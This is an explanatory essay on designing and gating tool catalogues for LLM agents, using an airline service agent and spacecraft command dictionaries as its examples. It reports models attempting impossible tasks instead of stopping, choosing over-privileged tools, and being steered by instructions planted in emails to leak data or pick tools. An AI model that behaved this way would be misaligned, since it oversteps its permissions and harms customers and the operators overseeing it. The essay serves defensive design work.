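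This produced 1,036 tasks, and when people checked 283, over 94% were impossible. The prompt told each model to judge first whether it could do the task, and to stop if not. Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 attempted 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B attempted 73.9%. On τ-bench, an older version of the customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.5 attempted 35.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 99.1%. The τ-bench figures need some caution, because no model completed more than 26% of the original tasks there. Using separate agents for planning and execution lowered the average rate of attempting impossible tasks across models from 54.6% to 17.5%.

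The same method could measure coverage before the airline deploys the agent. Several clerks would handle each request in a sample of real ones, using their full system, while software recorded the operations each clerk used. The catalogue covers a request if it contains every operation that one successful clerk used, and probably doesn't if it lacks an operation that every successful clerk used. A person would have to judge the remaining requests. For the misspelled name, one clerk might edit the ticket and another might cancel it and book again. Both would look up the booking, which the agent can also do, so checking only the operations they share would wrongly suggest that the catalogue covers the request.

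A tool such as `hand_over(booking_id, request)` gives the agent a correct action when no other tool fits. Each call passes the customer to a clerk and records a request that the catalogue may not cover. Counting these calls will underestimate the number of uncovered requests, because an agent that carries on with the wrong tool never hands over. Staff would also have to read a sample of the conversations that ended without a handover.

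## Choosing among many tools, and the pressure to add more

Staff who read the requests that `hand_over` has recorded will naturally want to add a tool for each. The airline might add `correct_name` for misspelled tickets, then `issue_voucher`, then `change_seat`. Making tools easier to check also increases their number. If the airline splits `manage_booking` so that each action has its own precondition, one tool becomes four. Removing a tool is harder than adding one, because some customers then lose a service they had.

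In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025) studied 116 official MCP servers, most of which pass requests on to an existing web API. The servers' developers had mostly resisted this pressure. GitHub's API had over 600 operations and its MCP server had 51 tools, while Slack's API had over 200 methods and its server had 8 tools. The median server exposed 19% of the available operations. Automatic conversion, with one tool per operation, can produce hundreds or thousands of tools from a large API.

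Mastouri and colleagues cut the median number of tools per API by a third by leaving out kinds of operation that developers usually omit and merging tools that list a collection with tools that fetch one item from it. The airline could merge `list_bookings` with `get_booking`, and the gate would lose little because both only read. Adding `cancel_booking` to the merged tool would recreate the problems of `manage_booking`.

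### How a model picks a tool

The model receives the tool definitions as text, along with the conversation, and writes the name of a tool one token at a time. No separate step compares the request with each tool, so any wording in the definitions can change the choice. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are wrong tools and wrong parameters, especially when names are similar, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A request like "Let the team know the flight is late" could fit either. Constrained decoding ensures the model names one of the defined tools, but it can still name the wrong one.

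Li and colleagues measured which parts of a definition matter. They gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 50 requests for each of five tasks, such as sending an email. Each time, the model chose among two, three or five tools that could all do the job and that differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameter schema. The researchers rotated the order of the tools and fitted this model to the choices:

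Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common form of the name or schema, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise, and γᵢ is the advantage of the tool's position in the list. Having xᵢ = 1 multiplies a tool's odds by e^β. Among the effects that were clearly different from zero, the median size of β was 3.82 for schemas, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names, which multiplies them by about 4.

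When the researchers renamed the email tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1% to 10% of the time, probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal number instead of an email address. Renaming it to `receiver` left the rate at 35% to 51%. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field. Names had weaker effects. When two tools for placing an order differed only in a name, all five models chose whichever came first at least 92% of the time.

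Every tool in the main comparisons was a correct choice, so these figures show what decides the choice when the request doesn't, not error rates. When a request asked to copy a second person and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. The airline should therefore avoid offering two tools for the same job and should test its agent with the tools listed in several orders.

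### Accuracy as the catalogue grows

Articles about tool selection often cite an accuracy loss of up to 85%, a figure from *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025). The study took 858 requests from the BFCL benchmark and added random functions to each request's function list until the definitions filled between 8,000 and 120,000 tokens. As the lists grew, accuracy fell by 7% to 85% across GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and several small models with about 8 billion parameters. This range excludes Mistral-Large, which was also tested. *LongFuncEval* attributes the losses to formatting errors and invented content. Constrained decoding now prevents many formatting errors, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

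*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 361 desktop tasks, such as copying a spreadsheet column. At each step the agent could click, type or call a tool, and the list normally included only tools for the application in use. With all 158 tools listed, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, or by about 18 tasks. The model also used tools less, which the researchers attribute to the length of the definitions. But part of the fall could be chance, because shuffling the shorter list without adding tools raised success from 20.5% to 22.7%.

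Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on the tasks for which more tools were useful. Those tasks were also harder for it when it had no tools, so this may not be another effect of having many tools.

Tests on 2026 models show smaller effects. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 a catalogue of 128 deliberately similar tools for retail and telecom customer service. In one test, the researchers replaced each wrong call with the correct one before the next step. The model chose the expected tool 57.2% of the time with all 128 tools visible and 61.9% with a shortlist of five. In another test, the model continued from its own calls until it had dealt with a customer's message. It succeeded 58.2% of the time with the full catalogue and 58.3% with 23% of the tools visible. Showing fewer tools cut input tokens per step by 61% but did not help the model complete more work.

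#### How long a shortlist should be

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it also contains more wrong ones. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, propose a measure that corrects for chance:

bits over random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is how often the shortlist contains the right tool, and P_rand is how often a random list of the same length would. If one of N tools is right and the list has K tools, P_rand is K/N. In a catalogue of 370 functions, a list of five has a P_rand of 1.35%. A word-matching search put the right function on such a list for 84.2% of requests, which gives about 6 bits. A list of 50 contained it for 90.8% of requests, but a random list of 50 would contain it 13.5% of the time, so the measure falls to 2.7 bits.

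They then made Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose one function from each shortlist, for 120 requests:

| Functions shown | Right one is on the list | Claude chooses it when it is there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| About 2, with a length that varies by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise the third column, in which the shorter lists do better. But that column excludes requests for which the list lacked the right function, and the shorter lists lack it for more of the difficult requests. For the 23 requests where the search ranked the right function second to fifth, Claude chose correctly for 14 with five functions and for about 11 with the varying list. Overall, the five-function list was ahead by two requests out of 120, which is too few to show a real difference.

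When the search gave Claude five functions to choose from, it left out the right one for 19 requests, and Claude chose wrongly for another 13. Improving the search would therefore help more than shortening the list. The researchers never gave Claude all 370 functions, so the test can't show whether a shortlist works better than the full catalogue.

The measure also doesn't answer that question. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, apply it to a set of 58 tools, of which four suit a typical task. The score is at most 1.7 bits for showing five tools, 0.28 for 20 and zero for all 58. They conclude that agents should filter aggressively. But the full list scores zero by definition, because no selection has happened yet, and the model may still select a suitable tool from it.

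The number of tools may also matter less than how similar they are. *SPRING-5* (2026) compared agents that had one, five or ten tools, all with unrelated purposes. Calling a badly documented tool cost about 13 times as much as the ideal in all three cases. Ten tools is a small catalogue, but the result suggests that adding a baggage tool confuses a refund agent less than adding a second refund tool.

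### Errors over many steps

If an agent chooses the right tool with probability p at each step, and any wrong choice makes the task fail, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to choose correctly about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. If it corrects four errors in five, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 20 steps about 82% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same few difficult conversations, it could still succeed in 95% of conversations. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that many unexpected choices do little harm. At 57.2% per step, a turn with three calls would succeed only 19% of the time if every unexpected choice made the turn fail. The model completed 58.2%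 of its turns, which were judged mainly by the final state of the database, so a turn could succeed even if the model took a detour.

Whether the agent can repair an error depends on the tool. If it looks up the wrong booking, it can correct the error with one more call, but it may be unable to undo a cancellation.

### Search, routing and grouping

Anthropic gives an example of five servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. That is also far more tools than Claude's strict mode accepts in one request. Its tool search loads definitions only when Claude needs them:

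1. The developer sends every definition to the API and marks the less common ones with `defer_loading: true`.
2. Claude starts with the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and the few tools that the developer left loaded.
3. When Claude needs something else, it searches the names and descriptions.
4. The API adds the full definitions of the matching tools, typically three to five.

In Anthropic's example, tool search cut the tokens in use before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. In internal tests with large tool catalogues, it raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say how many there were.

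A tool search can also miss the tool the agent needs. On API-Bank, a small benchmark, GPT-5.4 chose the expected tool 82.4% of the time with every tool visible. When Kher and colleagues showed it only the five whose descriptions best matched the conversation, the rate fell to 72.7%. Their method, TRACER, raised it to 88.3%. TRACER stores the sequences of calls from earlier successful runs, finds where they match the calls made so far, and ranks the tools that were called next. After `get_booking`, for example, it might offer `cancel_booking` and `issue_refund`. A newly added tool has no history, so TRACER can find it only through the weaker search by description.

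Tool search gets less accurate as catalogues grow. In a test with the small model Qwen3-4B, *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports that a standard search's F1 score, which penalises both missed and irrelevant tools, fell from 0.50 with 4,000 tools to 0.42 with 8,000. Rai found that a shortlisting step included only 65% of the needed tools from a catalogue of 200 and 44% from 2,000. With 2,000 tools, an agent using this step completed four of ten tasks, but it completed nine when a failure triggered one retry with the full catalogue and a limit on further attempts. Agents therefore need a way to search again after a poor shortlist.

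Routing sends a request to one part of the catalogue before the agent chooses a tool. The airline could route each conversation to bookings, baggage or loyalty points, each with its own tools. Grouping arranges the tools in a tree, so that software can discard whole branches first. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that grouping helped GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models on 100 tasks. With one of the GPT-5.6 models, the advantage grew as 30 and then 50 random tools were added to each task.

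#### Whether newer models still need them

| Model | Test | All tools visible | Fewer tools visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 158 desktop tools | 15.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's internal test | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's internal test | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 128 service tools, whole turns | 58.2% | 58.3% |

Only the two Claude rows allow a direct comparison between models. Tool search raised Opus 4's score by 25 points and Opus 4.5's by 8.6, and Opus 4.5 scored higher without search than Opus 4 did with it. The gain seems to shrink as models improve, but the GPT-5.6 results suggest it hasn't disappeared.

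Newer models still need search or routing when the catalogue is very large. In Rai's test, a Qwen model completed nine of ten tasks with 200 tools listed in full, using about 47,000 tokens per turn. A list of 2,000 tools didn't fit in its input, but an agent that searched the catalogue and wrote code still completed nine tasks. With a few dozen clearly different tools, the main benefit of search or routing is probably lower cost. Anthropic says that search helps less with fewer than ten tools, or when every session uses most of them, so the airline's original five should stay loaded.

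### Reviewing a catalogue that keeps changing

Hiding definitions from the model makes its choice easier but doesn't reduce what the airline has to review. The airline's five tools make 10 pairs, while Anthropic's 58 tools make 58 × 57 / 2 = 1,653. Doubling the catalogue to 116 tools would give 6,670. A pair matters when one tool changes what the other can safely do, as `change_fare` did to the refund limit, or when one can read data that the other can send out.

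The 58 tools come from GitHub (35), Slack (11), Sentry (5), Grafana (5) and Splunk (2). In 982 of the pairs, or 59%, the two tools belong to different services. An agent might read a private issue on GitHub and post it in a Slack channel. Neither GitHub nor Slack can review that combination on its own, so the company that connects the servers has to do it.

Rules that apply to each tool separately make this manageable. An invariant such as the refund limit needs one proof per tool, so 58 proofs instead of one for each of the 1,653 pairs. A provenance rule can cover every combination of reading and sending. If 12 tools read private data and 6 send data out, one rule replaces 72 reviews. Someone still has to classify each tool correctly, and the rules cover only harms that someone anticipated.

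A catalogue from outside servers can also change after the review. A server's operator can add a tool, reword a description or rename a parameter, and small edits can change which server handles a request. Suppose the airline connects two servers that each offer `send_email`, and one of them adds an optional `cc` field. Judging by Li and colleagues' tests, the agent would then try to send any email that needs a copy through that server, along with the customer's details. A gate that validates calls against its saved copy of the schema would block the new field. But a fuller description can also attract calls, and the gate would not block those because the schema is unchanged.

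The gate should therefore identify each tool by its server as well as its name. The airline should save whole definitions as well as schemas, and show the model only the saved copies. Tools that a server adds later should stay blocked until someone reviews them.

### Tools the model sees and tools the gate permits

| | The gate permits it | The gate blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model sees it** | The agent can use the tool | The agent may try it, and wastes a step |
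| **The model doesn't see it** | A call still runs if the model finds or guesses the name | The tool has no effect |

Tool search changes only which tools the model sees, and Claude can still load a deferred tool by searching for it. If the airline defers `pay_compensation`, a tool its clerks use to pay any amount, the agent could still find it when a customer asks for money back or an email contains the tool's name. A safety argument therefore has to cover every tool the gate permits.

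If every permitted call is safe, choosing the wrong tool only makes the agent less useful. An agent that checks a booking when the customer asked about luggage wastes her time, and the airline can accept some of these errors while it improves the tool descriptions. If the gate permits `pay_compensation` without a limit, the same kind of mistake pays out money, which is a safety failure. At 10,000 conversations a day, a mistake that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000 would happen about once a day.

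A tool's safety depends on the rules around it. The gate stops `cancel_booking` from cancelling a stranger's booking, but if a customer has two bookings, the agent can still cancel the wrong one. The airline should therefore ask her to confirm the flight and date first.

Models differ widely in how often they choose a more powerful tool than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports rates from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B on its strict measure. Adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description lowered the rate by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and from 5.7% to 2.4% for GPT-5.2, with no measurable change for Claude. Better descriptions can reduce these choices but don't eliminate them, while a gate that blocks the tool stops the call whichever model makes it.

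The airline can also permit different tools in different conversations. If it divides 60 tools into six groups of ten and permits one group per conversation, it has 270 pairs of tools to review within conversations instead of 1,770. The gate should take the group from the login session or from a menu the customer uses, because if a model chose the group, text in an email could influence which tools the gate permits. The proof of the refund limit still has to cover all 60 tools, because changes to the airline's records outlast a conversation.

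## Spacecraft command dictionaries as a precedent

Spacecraft operators also work from a catalogue, called a command dictionary, and after launch they have almost no other way to change what the spacecraft does. The dictionary lists each command's name, its argument types and the number that identifies it on board. Ground software encodes a command as a packet of bits, an antenna sends it, and software on the spacecraft decodes the packet and runs the matching code. Space agencies have decades of experience with typed and enumerated actions, including the loss of a Mars orbiter after a command from its own team.

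### One command in F Prime

F Prime is an open-source framework for spacecraft software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). NASA's *FPP JSON Dictionary Specification* describes the format of its dictionaries and includes this sample command, shown here without its comments and one minor field:

```json
{
  "name": "M1.SyncParams",
  "commandKind": "sync",
  "opcode": 256,
  "formalParams": [
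    { "name": "param1",
      "type": { "name": "U32", "kind": "integer", "size": 32, "signed": false } },
    { "name": "param2",
      "type": { "name": "string", "kind": "string", "size": 80 } }
  ]
}
```

The `opcode` is the number that goes into the packet. The first argument is a `U32`, an unsigned 32-bit integer, so it can be anything from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The second is a string of at most 80 bytes. `sync` means that the command runs at once instead of waiting in a queue. Apart from the opcode, this is close to a tool definition in the Model Context Protocol. The resemblance is closer in AIT, a toolkit for ground software. Its *Command Dictionary Introduction* describes how AIT checks the dictionary file itself against a JSON Schema.

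On board, a component called the command dispatcher receives every packet. JPL's *Command Dispatch Functionality* describes what it does:

1. When the software starts, each component registers its opcodes in a table, which has room for 150 by default.
2. The dispatcher decodes an incoming packet and looks up the opcode. It rejects a packet that it can't decode or an opcode that isn't in the table, and logs an error.
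3. It gives the command a sequence number, adds it to a list of pending commands and passes it to the component that registered the opcode.
4. When the component reports success or failure, the dispatcher passes the report to whoever sent the command.

According to JPL's *Svc::CmdDispatcher Component*, F Prime's standard sequencer, which runs stored lists of commands, cancels the rest of the list after any response other than "OK". An agent program usually lets the model try something else. Stopping suits a spacecraft because engineers can work out what happened before they send more commands, but a customer using an airline's agent is waiting for an answer.

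The dictionary's types leave a lot unchecked. JPL's *Dictionary Capabilities* lists low and high limits for telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends back, but not for command arguments. If a heater command takes a temperature as a number, the dictionary accepts both 40 and 4,000 degrees, so the heater's own code has to reject 4,000. The dictionary also has no field for how dangerous a command is, so a command that does nothing has the same kind of entry as one that fires a thruster.

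Because the packet contains only a number, the ground and the spacecraft must use the same dictionary. If a software update reassigned opcode 256 to another command and the ground kept the old dictionary, operators would approve one action and the spacecraft would carry out another. Premise 2 would then fail, as it does when a gate and a shell interpret one string differently. F Prime dictionaries record the project's version number, which operators can compare with the version on board.

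### Marking the consequence of a command

XTCE (XML Telemetric and Command Exchange) is a standard format for sharing dictionaries between missions and software packages. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, maintains it, and CCSDS, the space agencies' standards committee, published a guide to its elements, *XML Telemetric and Command Exchange (XTCE)* (2021). In the schema, OMG describes the command section as the place where "all commands to be sent on this mission are listed".

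*XML Telemetric & Command Exchange (XTCE), v1.0* gives each command a list of arguments and, optionally, several kinds of safeguard. A thruster command could look like this, leaving out how its bits are encoded:

```xml
<MetaCommand name="FIRE_THRUSTER">
  <ArgumentList>
    <Argument name="duration_ms" argumentTypeRef="BurnDuration"/>
  </ArgumentList>
  <TransmissionConstraintList>
    <TransmissionConstraint>
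      <Comparison parameterRef="THRUSTER_STATE" value="ARMED"/>
    </TransmissionConstraint>
  </TransmissionConstraintList>
  <DefaultSignificance consequenceLevel="critical"/>
</MetaCommand>
```

The type `BurnDuration` can have a valid range, such as 20 to 2,000 milliseconds. The transmission constraint requires the latest telemetry to show that the thruster is armed before the ground sends the command. `DefaultSignificance` marks how serious the command's consequences are, so control software can warn the operator or ask for confirmation. XTCE also has verifiers, which check the telemetry for signs that the spacecraft accepted and completed the command, and interlocks, which hold back later commands until this one reaches a chosen stage.

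Rice (2009) reported in *DefaultSignicance element can have no content at all* that all three attributes of XTCE's DefaultSignificance element were optional, including the consequence level. A dictionary could therefore mark a command as significant without indicating how. The resolution for XTCE 1.2 proposed making the level mandatory. Yamcs is mission-control software that uses XTCE, and its documentation page *Class Significance* lists levels that correspond to the international standard ISO 14950.

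A spacecraft team can rely on these labels, unlike annotations from an untrusted MCP server, because the people who write the dictionary are also responsible for the spacecraft. An airline that connects to another company's server would have to write its own labels.

Like the airline's check on the refund total, a check of a transmission constraint can be out of date by the time the command runs. A signal takes 18.5 hours to travel between Earth and Voyager 2, according to NASA (2023), so the ground checks constraints against data that will be 37 hours old when the command arrives. The spacecraft has to repeat the check itself for anything that can change in that time.

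### Safeguards for hazardous commands

NASA's software engineering handbook requires software that controls hazards to check prerequisites before it executes a safety-critical command. It also states that "no single software event or action is allowed to initiate an identified hazard."

Engineers often meet this rule with a pair of commands. The first arms a device, for example by closing a switch between the battery and a valve, and the second fires it. Until someone arms the device, the open switch is an inhibit, meaning it blocks the hazard whatever else the software does. A fire command sent by mistake before then has no effect.

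Requiring separate arm and fire commands helps only if a single mistake can't trigger both. Suppose an unwanted arm command and an unwanted fire command each occur once in 1,000 operations. If the errors are independent, both occur together once in a million operations. If one script always sends both commands, a single mistaken call sends both, and the rate is back to one in 1,000. Under NASA's guidance on software safety assessments, reviewers should therefore confirm that inhibits are independent and look more closely at software that controls several inhibits on one hazard.

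An airline that split `issue_refund` into `arm_refund` and `fire_refund` would gain little if the same agent could call both, because a model that had decided to pay the wrong customer would call one and then the other. The second step has to come from someone or something else, such as the customer confirming the booking on the airline's website.

Most of NASA's other requirements have simple counterparts. The ones about overrides and the order of commands come from another revision of the same NASA list:

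| Requirement for safety-critical software | A counterpart at the airline |
|---|---|
| It checks prerequisites before a safety-critical command | The gate compares each refund with the price paid |
| It rejects commands that arrive out of order, if the wrong order could cause a hazard | The gate refuses a refund on a booking that is still active |
| An operator needs at least two independent actions to override it | Two clerks must approve a payment above the limit |
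| It detects accidental changes to memory and returns to a known safe state | A nightly job compares refund totals with the bank's records and stops refunds if they differ |
| No single software action can start a hazard | The bank enforces its own daily cap on what the airline's account pays out |

### Checking a whole sequence before upload

Mars rovers receive commands in batches because the signal delay makes it impractical to steer them live. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues) describes how a team of about ten drivers prepared each day's commands for Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004. A typical day took more than 100 commands per rover, and some days took 500. The paper compares the work to writing hundreds of lines of low-level code every day when a single bug could mean losing a rover worth about $400 million.

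Two programs checked the work. The first was an editor that contained the entire command dictionary. It limited each argument with a list of valid keywords, a numeric range, a maximum length or a regular expression, much the same rules that JSON Schema supports. The second simulated the commands that moved the rover or its arm, tracked the rover's position and checked for collisions and joints pushed past their limits.

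In one case, a command set the angles of the arm's five joints, and the next command rotated the tools at the end of the arm. The simulation showed that an X-ray instrument would hit the rover's forearm. A reader would not have guessed this from the angles, and the rotation was dangerous only because of where the previous command had left the arm. The sequence caused the problem, as it did with the airline's cancellation and refund.

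A person caught another mistake that the automatic checks had missed. A driver had entered 0.1 instead of 1.0 for the arm's speed, and both values are valid. The arm moved very slowly in the animation, so the driver looked up the command and corrected it. A similar mistake at the airline would be refunding 3,000 cents to a customer who is owed 30,000. A rule against overpayment wouldn't catch it, but a clerk who sees "paid $300, refunding $30" probably would.

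Operators also check sequences against flight rules, which are written limits on operating a particular spacecraft. Tech Briefs reports that the tool for Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter runs more than 50 checks on each sequence, some of which only summarise data for a person to inspect. For the Curiosity rover, separate programs calculate the resources a sequence will use and validate it (JPL's *RSVP for MSL*). Perseverance's simulator runs the rover's own flight software in a reconstruction of the Martian terrain, according to JPL's *Mars 2020 RSVP (Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform)* (2025). Using the flight software itself avoids the disagreements that arise when a checker only imitates the system it checks.

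All of this fits into a short working day. JPL's *Robot Sequencing and Visualization Platform (RSVP)* reports that Perseverance's tools had to meet a five-hour timeline. The daily plans reuse the dictionary, rules and simulator, which took years to prepare.

### The command that wrote to the wrong address

Mars Global Surveyor had orbited Mars for almost a decade when it fell silent in November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of a review board, traces the loss to a correction of a harmless difference between two numbers:

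1. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point in an emergency. The spacecraft kept two copies of this value, and the operators entered them at different times with slightly different precision.
2. A later readout of the memory revealed the mismatch. In June 2006, the team sent a direct memory command to fix it, but specified the wrong addresses. The command disabled the limits on the solar panels' movement and corrupted the emergency antenna direction.
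3. On 2 November, a routine command moved the solar panels, and one of them hit its mechanical stop. The spacecraft's software concluded that the panel was stuck and switched to its emergency mode.
4. In that mode, one battery faced the sun and overheated. The software mistook the heat for overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery couldn't supply the whole spacecraft.
5. The antenna now pointed away from Earth, so controllers couldn't see the problem. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.

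A command with a named parameter would have prevented the error in step 2. In F Prime, every stored parameter has a name, a type and two commands, one to set the value in temporary memory and one to save it permanently. An operator changes the antenna direction by sending the antenna's command and never types an address. She can watch the effect before she saves the value. She could still enter a wrong angle, but that wouldn't disable the solar panels' limits.

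Reading out the memory again after the June correction and comparing it with its intended contents should have revealed the two badly wrong values, since an earlier readout had revealed a difference too small to matter. The team had five months to do this. Simulating the November command would have helped only if the simulator had used the limits actually on board, not the ones the engineers believed were there.

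The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* mentions one planned recommendation, a more thorough review of all non-routine changes to stored data before upload. That review depends on someone recognising a change as non-routine, and the abstract of NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) entry on the loss describes the fatal upload as "a routine memory load command". Requiring the review for every direct memory write would remove the need to judge which changes are routine.

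#### Why operators keep such commands

A spacecraft's command dictionary can include a direct memory write as a typed command that takes an address and data. But the command can change almost anything on board, so it makes the action space open-ended again, as `run_shell` does for an agent. Commands that load new software are broader still.

Operators keep these commands because they can't repair a spacecraft by hand. NASA extended Mars Global Surveyor's mission four times, and no dictionary written before launch could have listed every adjustment needed over ten years. Agents have the same coverage problem, and the usual solution is the same for both. Developers provide named commands for the changes they expect, and people handle the rest under stricter review. At the airline, that would mean keeping tools that edit arbitrary records or the gate's own rules out of the agent's catalogue.

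### Voyager 2 and the value of a separate fallback

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands turned Voyager 2's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, according to JPL's *NASA Mission Update Voyager 2 Communications Pause*. The spacecraft could neither receive commands nor return data. A simulation that compared the antenna's final direction with the direction of Earth should have caught the error if it modelled the commands correctly. NASA's announcements don't make clear whether the mission ran such a check.

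Voyager was due to reset its orientation automatically in October, but the team didn't have to wait. NASA used its Canberra antenna to send a much stronger signal, which it called a "shout", telling the spacecraft to turn back. Data began to arrive again on 4 August.

The bad commands didn't disable Voyager's automatic reset, because it needed no message from Earth. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency mode used the antenna direction that the bad command had corrupted, so the same mistake caused the emergency and broke the recovery. An airline could easily build a safeguard with the same flaw. Suppose it emails customers whenever an agent changes their booking, so that they can report mistakes. If the agent can also change the email address, one wrong call can send the warnings about its other changes to the wrong address. The warnings should therefore go to the old address as well.

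### Drives that a language model planned

In December 2025, a language model proposed part of a rover's commands for the first time. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Human drivers normally choose the waypoints, the fixed positions that mark out a route, but for these drives Anthropic's Claude models chose them using orbital images and terrain slope data.

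Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, an XML-based language developed for the Mars Exploration Rovers. The engineers first gave Claude data and knowledge from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, and criticised and revised its own waypoints.

The plan then went through JPL's usual checks. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before the upload. Rover drivers also reviewed the route and divided it more finely in a narrow corridor, because ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't received gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on both sides. JPL's summary describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but this is true only of Claude's proposal,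 since the drivers changed the plan before it was sent to Mars.

JPL could use a new planner that it didn't fully understand because it checks each plan, regardless of what produced it. The proof of the refund limit works the same way. But two drives of a few hundred metres are too few to estimate how often the model would propose a dangerous route, or how often the checks would miss one. A simulation includes only the hazards in its terrain model. In 2009, the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out, although its drivers also had simulation tools. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reported the JPL engineers' estimate that the model could halve route-planning time.

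Perseverance also makes some decisions on Mars. Until October 2023, the ground team fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. Since then, onboard software has adjusted the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes, which has significantly reduced idle time (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). This software is a different kind of AI from a language model. It resembles an agent whose next step depends on what it has just observed, but it chooses when to do things, while a service agent also has to choose what to do.

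### How well the comparison holds

The differences in planning time and modeling are smaller than they look. A rover team sends hundreds of commands a day and doesn't spend months on each plan. An airline can model its booking system at least as well as JPL can model Mars, since a test copy of the database runs the same code as the real one. The airline can't model its customers, though, and a rover's dictionary has no equivalent of `send_message`.

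Human review doesn't transfer well from spacecraft to language-model agents. With ten drivers for 200 to 1,000 commands a day on two rovers, each driver handles 20 to 100 commands. If the airline's agents held 10,000 conversations a day with five calls in each, reviewing all 50,000 calls at that rate would take 500 to 2,500 people. Automatic checks on arguments, preconditions and sequences aren't limited by the number of reviewers.

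The airline has the advantage of a much shorter delay. Its gate can check the booking record at the moment of the refund, and the agent sees the result within seconds. Voyager's team waits 37 hours to learn whether a command worked. Mars is far enough away that a rover's drivers have to get a whole day's commands right in advance, and much of the machinery for simulating long sequences exists for that reason.

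The most serious difference between spacecraft and language-model agents is their exposure to attackers. NASA's commands come from trained employees who want the mission to succeed, whereas an agent reads text written by strangers, who may have planted instructions in it. A spacecraft dictionary has no field for provenance because its designers could assume that whoever prepared a command was on their side. The spacecraft precedent therefore supports typed commands and prerequisite checks as protection against mistakes, but it provides little evidence that they protect against deception.

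The consequence level is probably the part of XTCE most worth copying. MCP's annotations can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they can't show how much more serious it is to delete a customer's account than to refund $20. If the airline gave each tool a consequence level, the gate could let lookups run freely, apply the refund rules to payments and send clerks only the few calls that nobody can undo.
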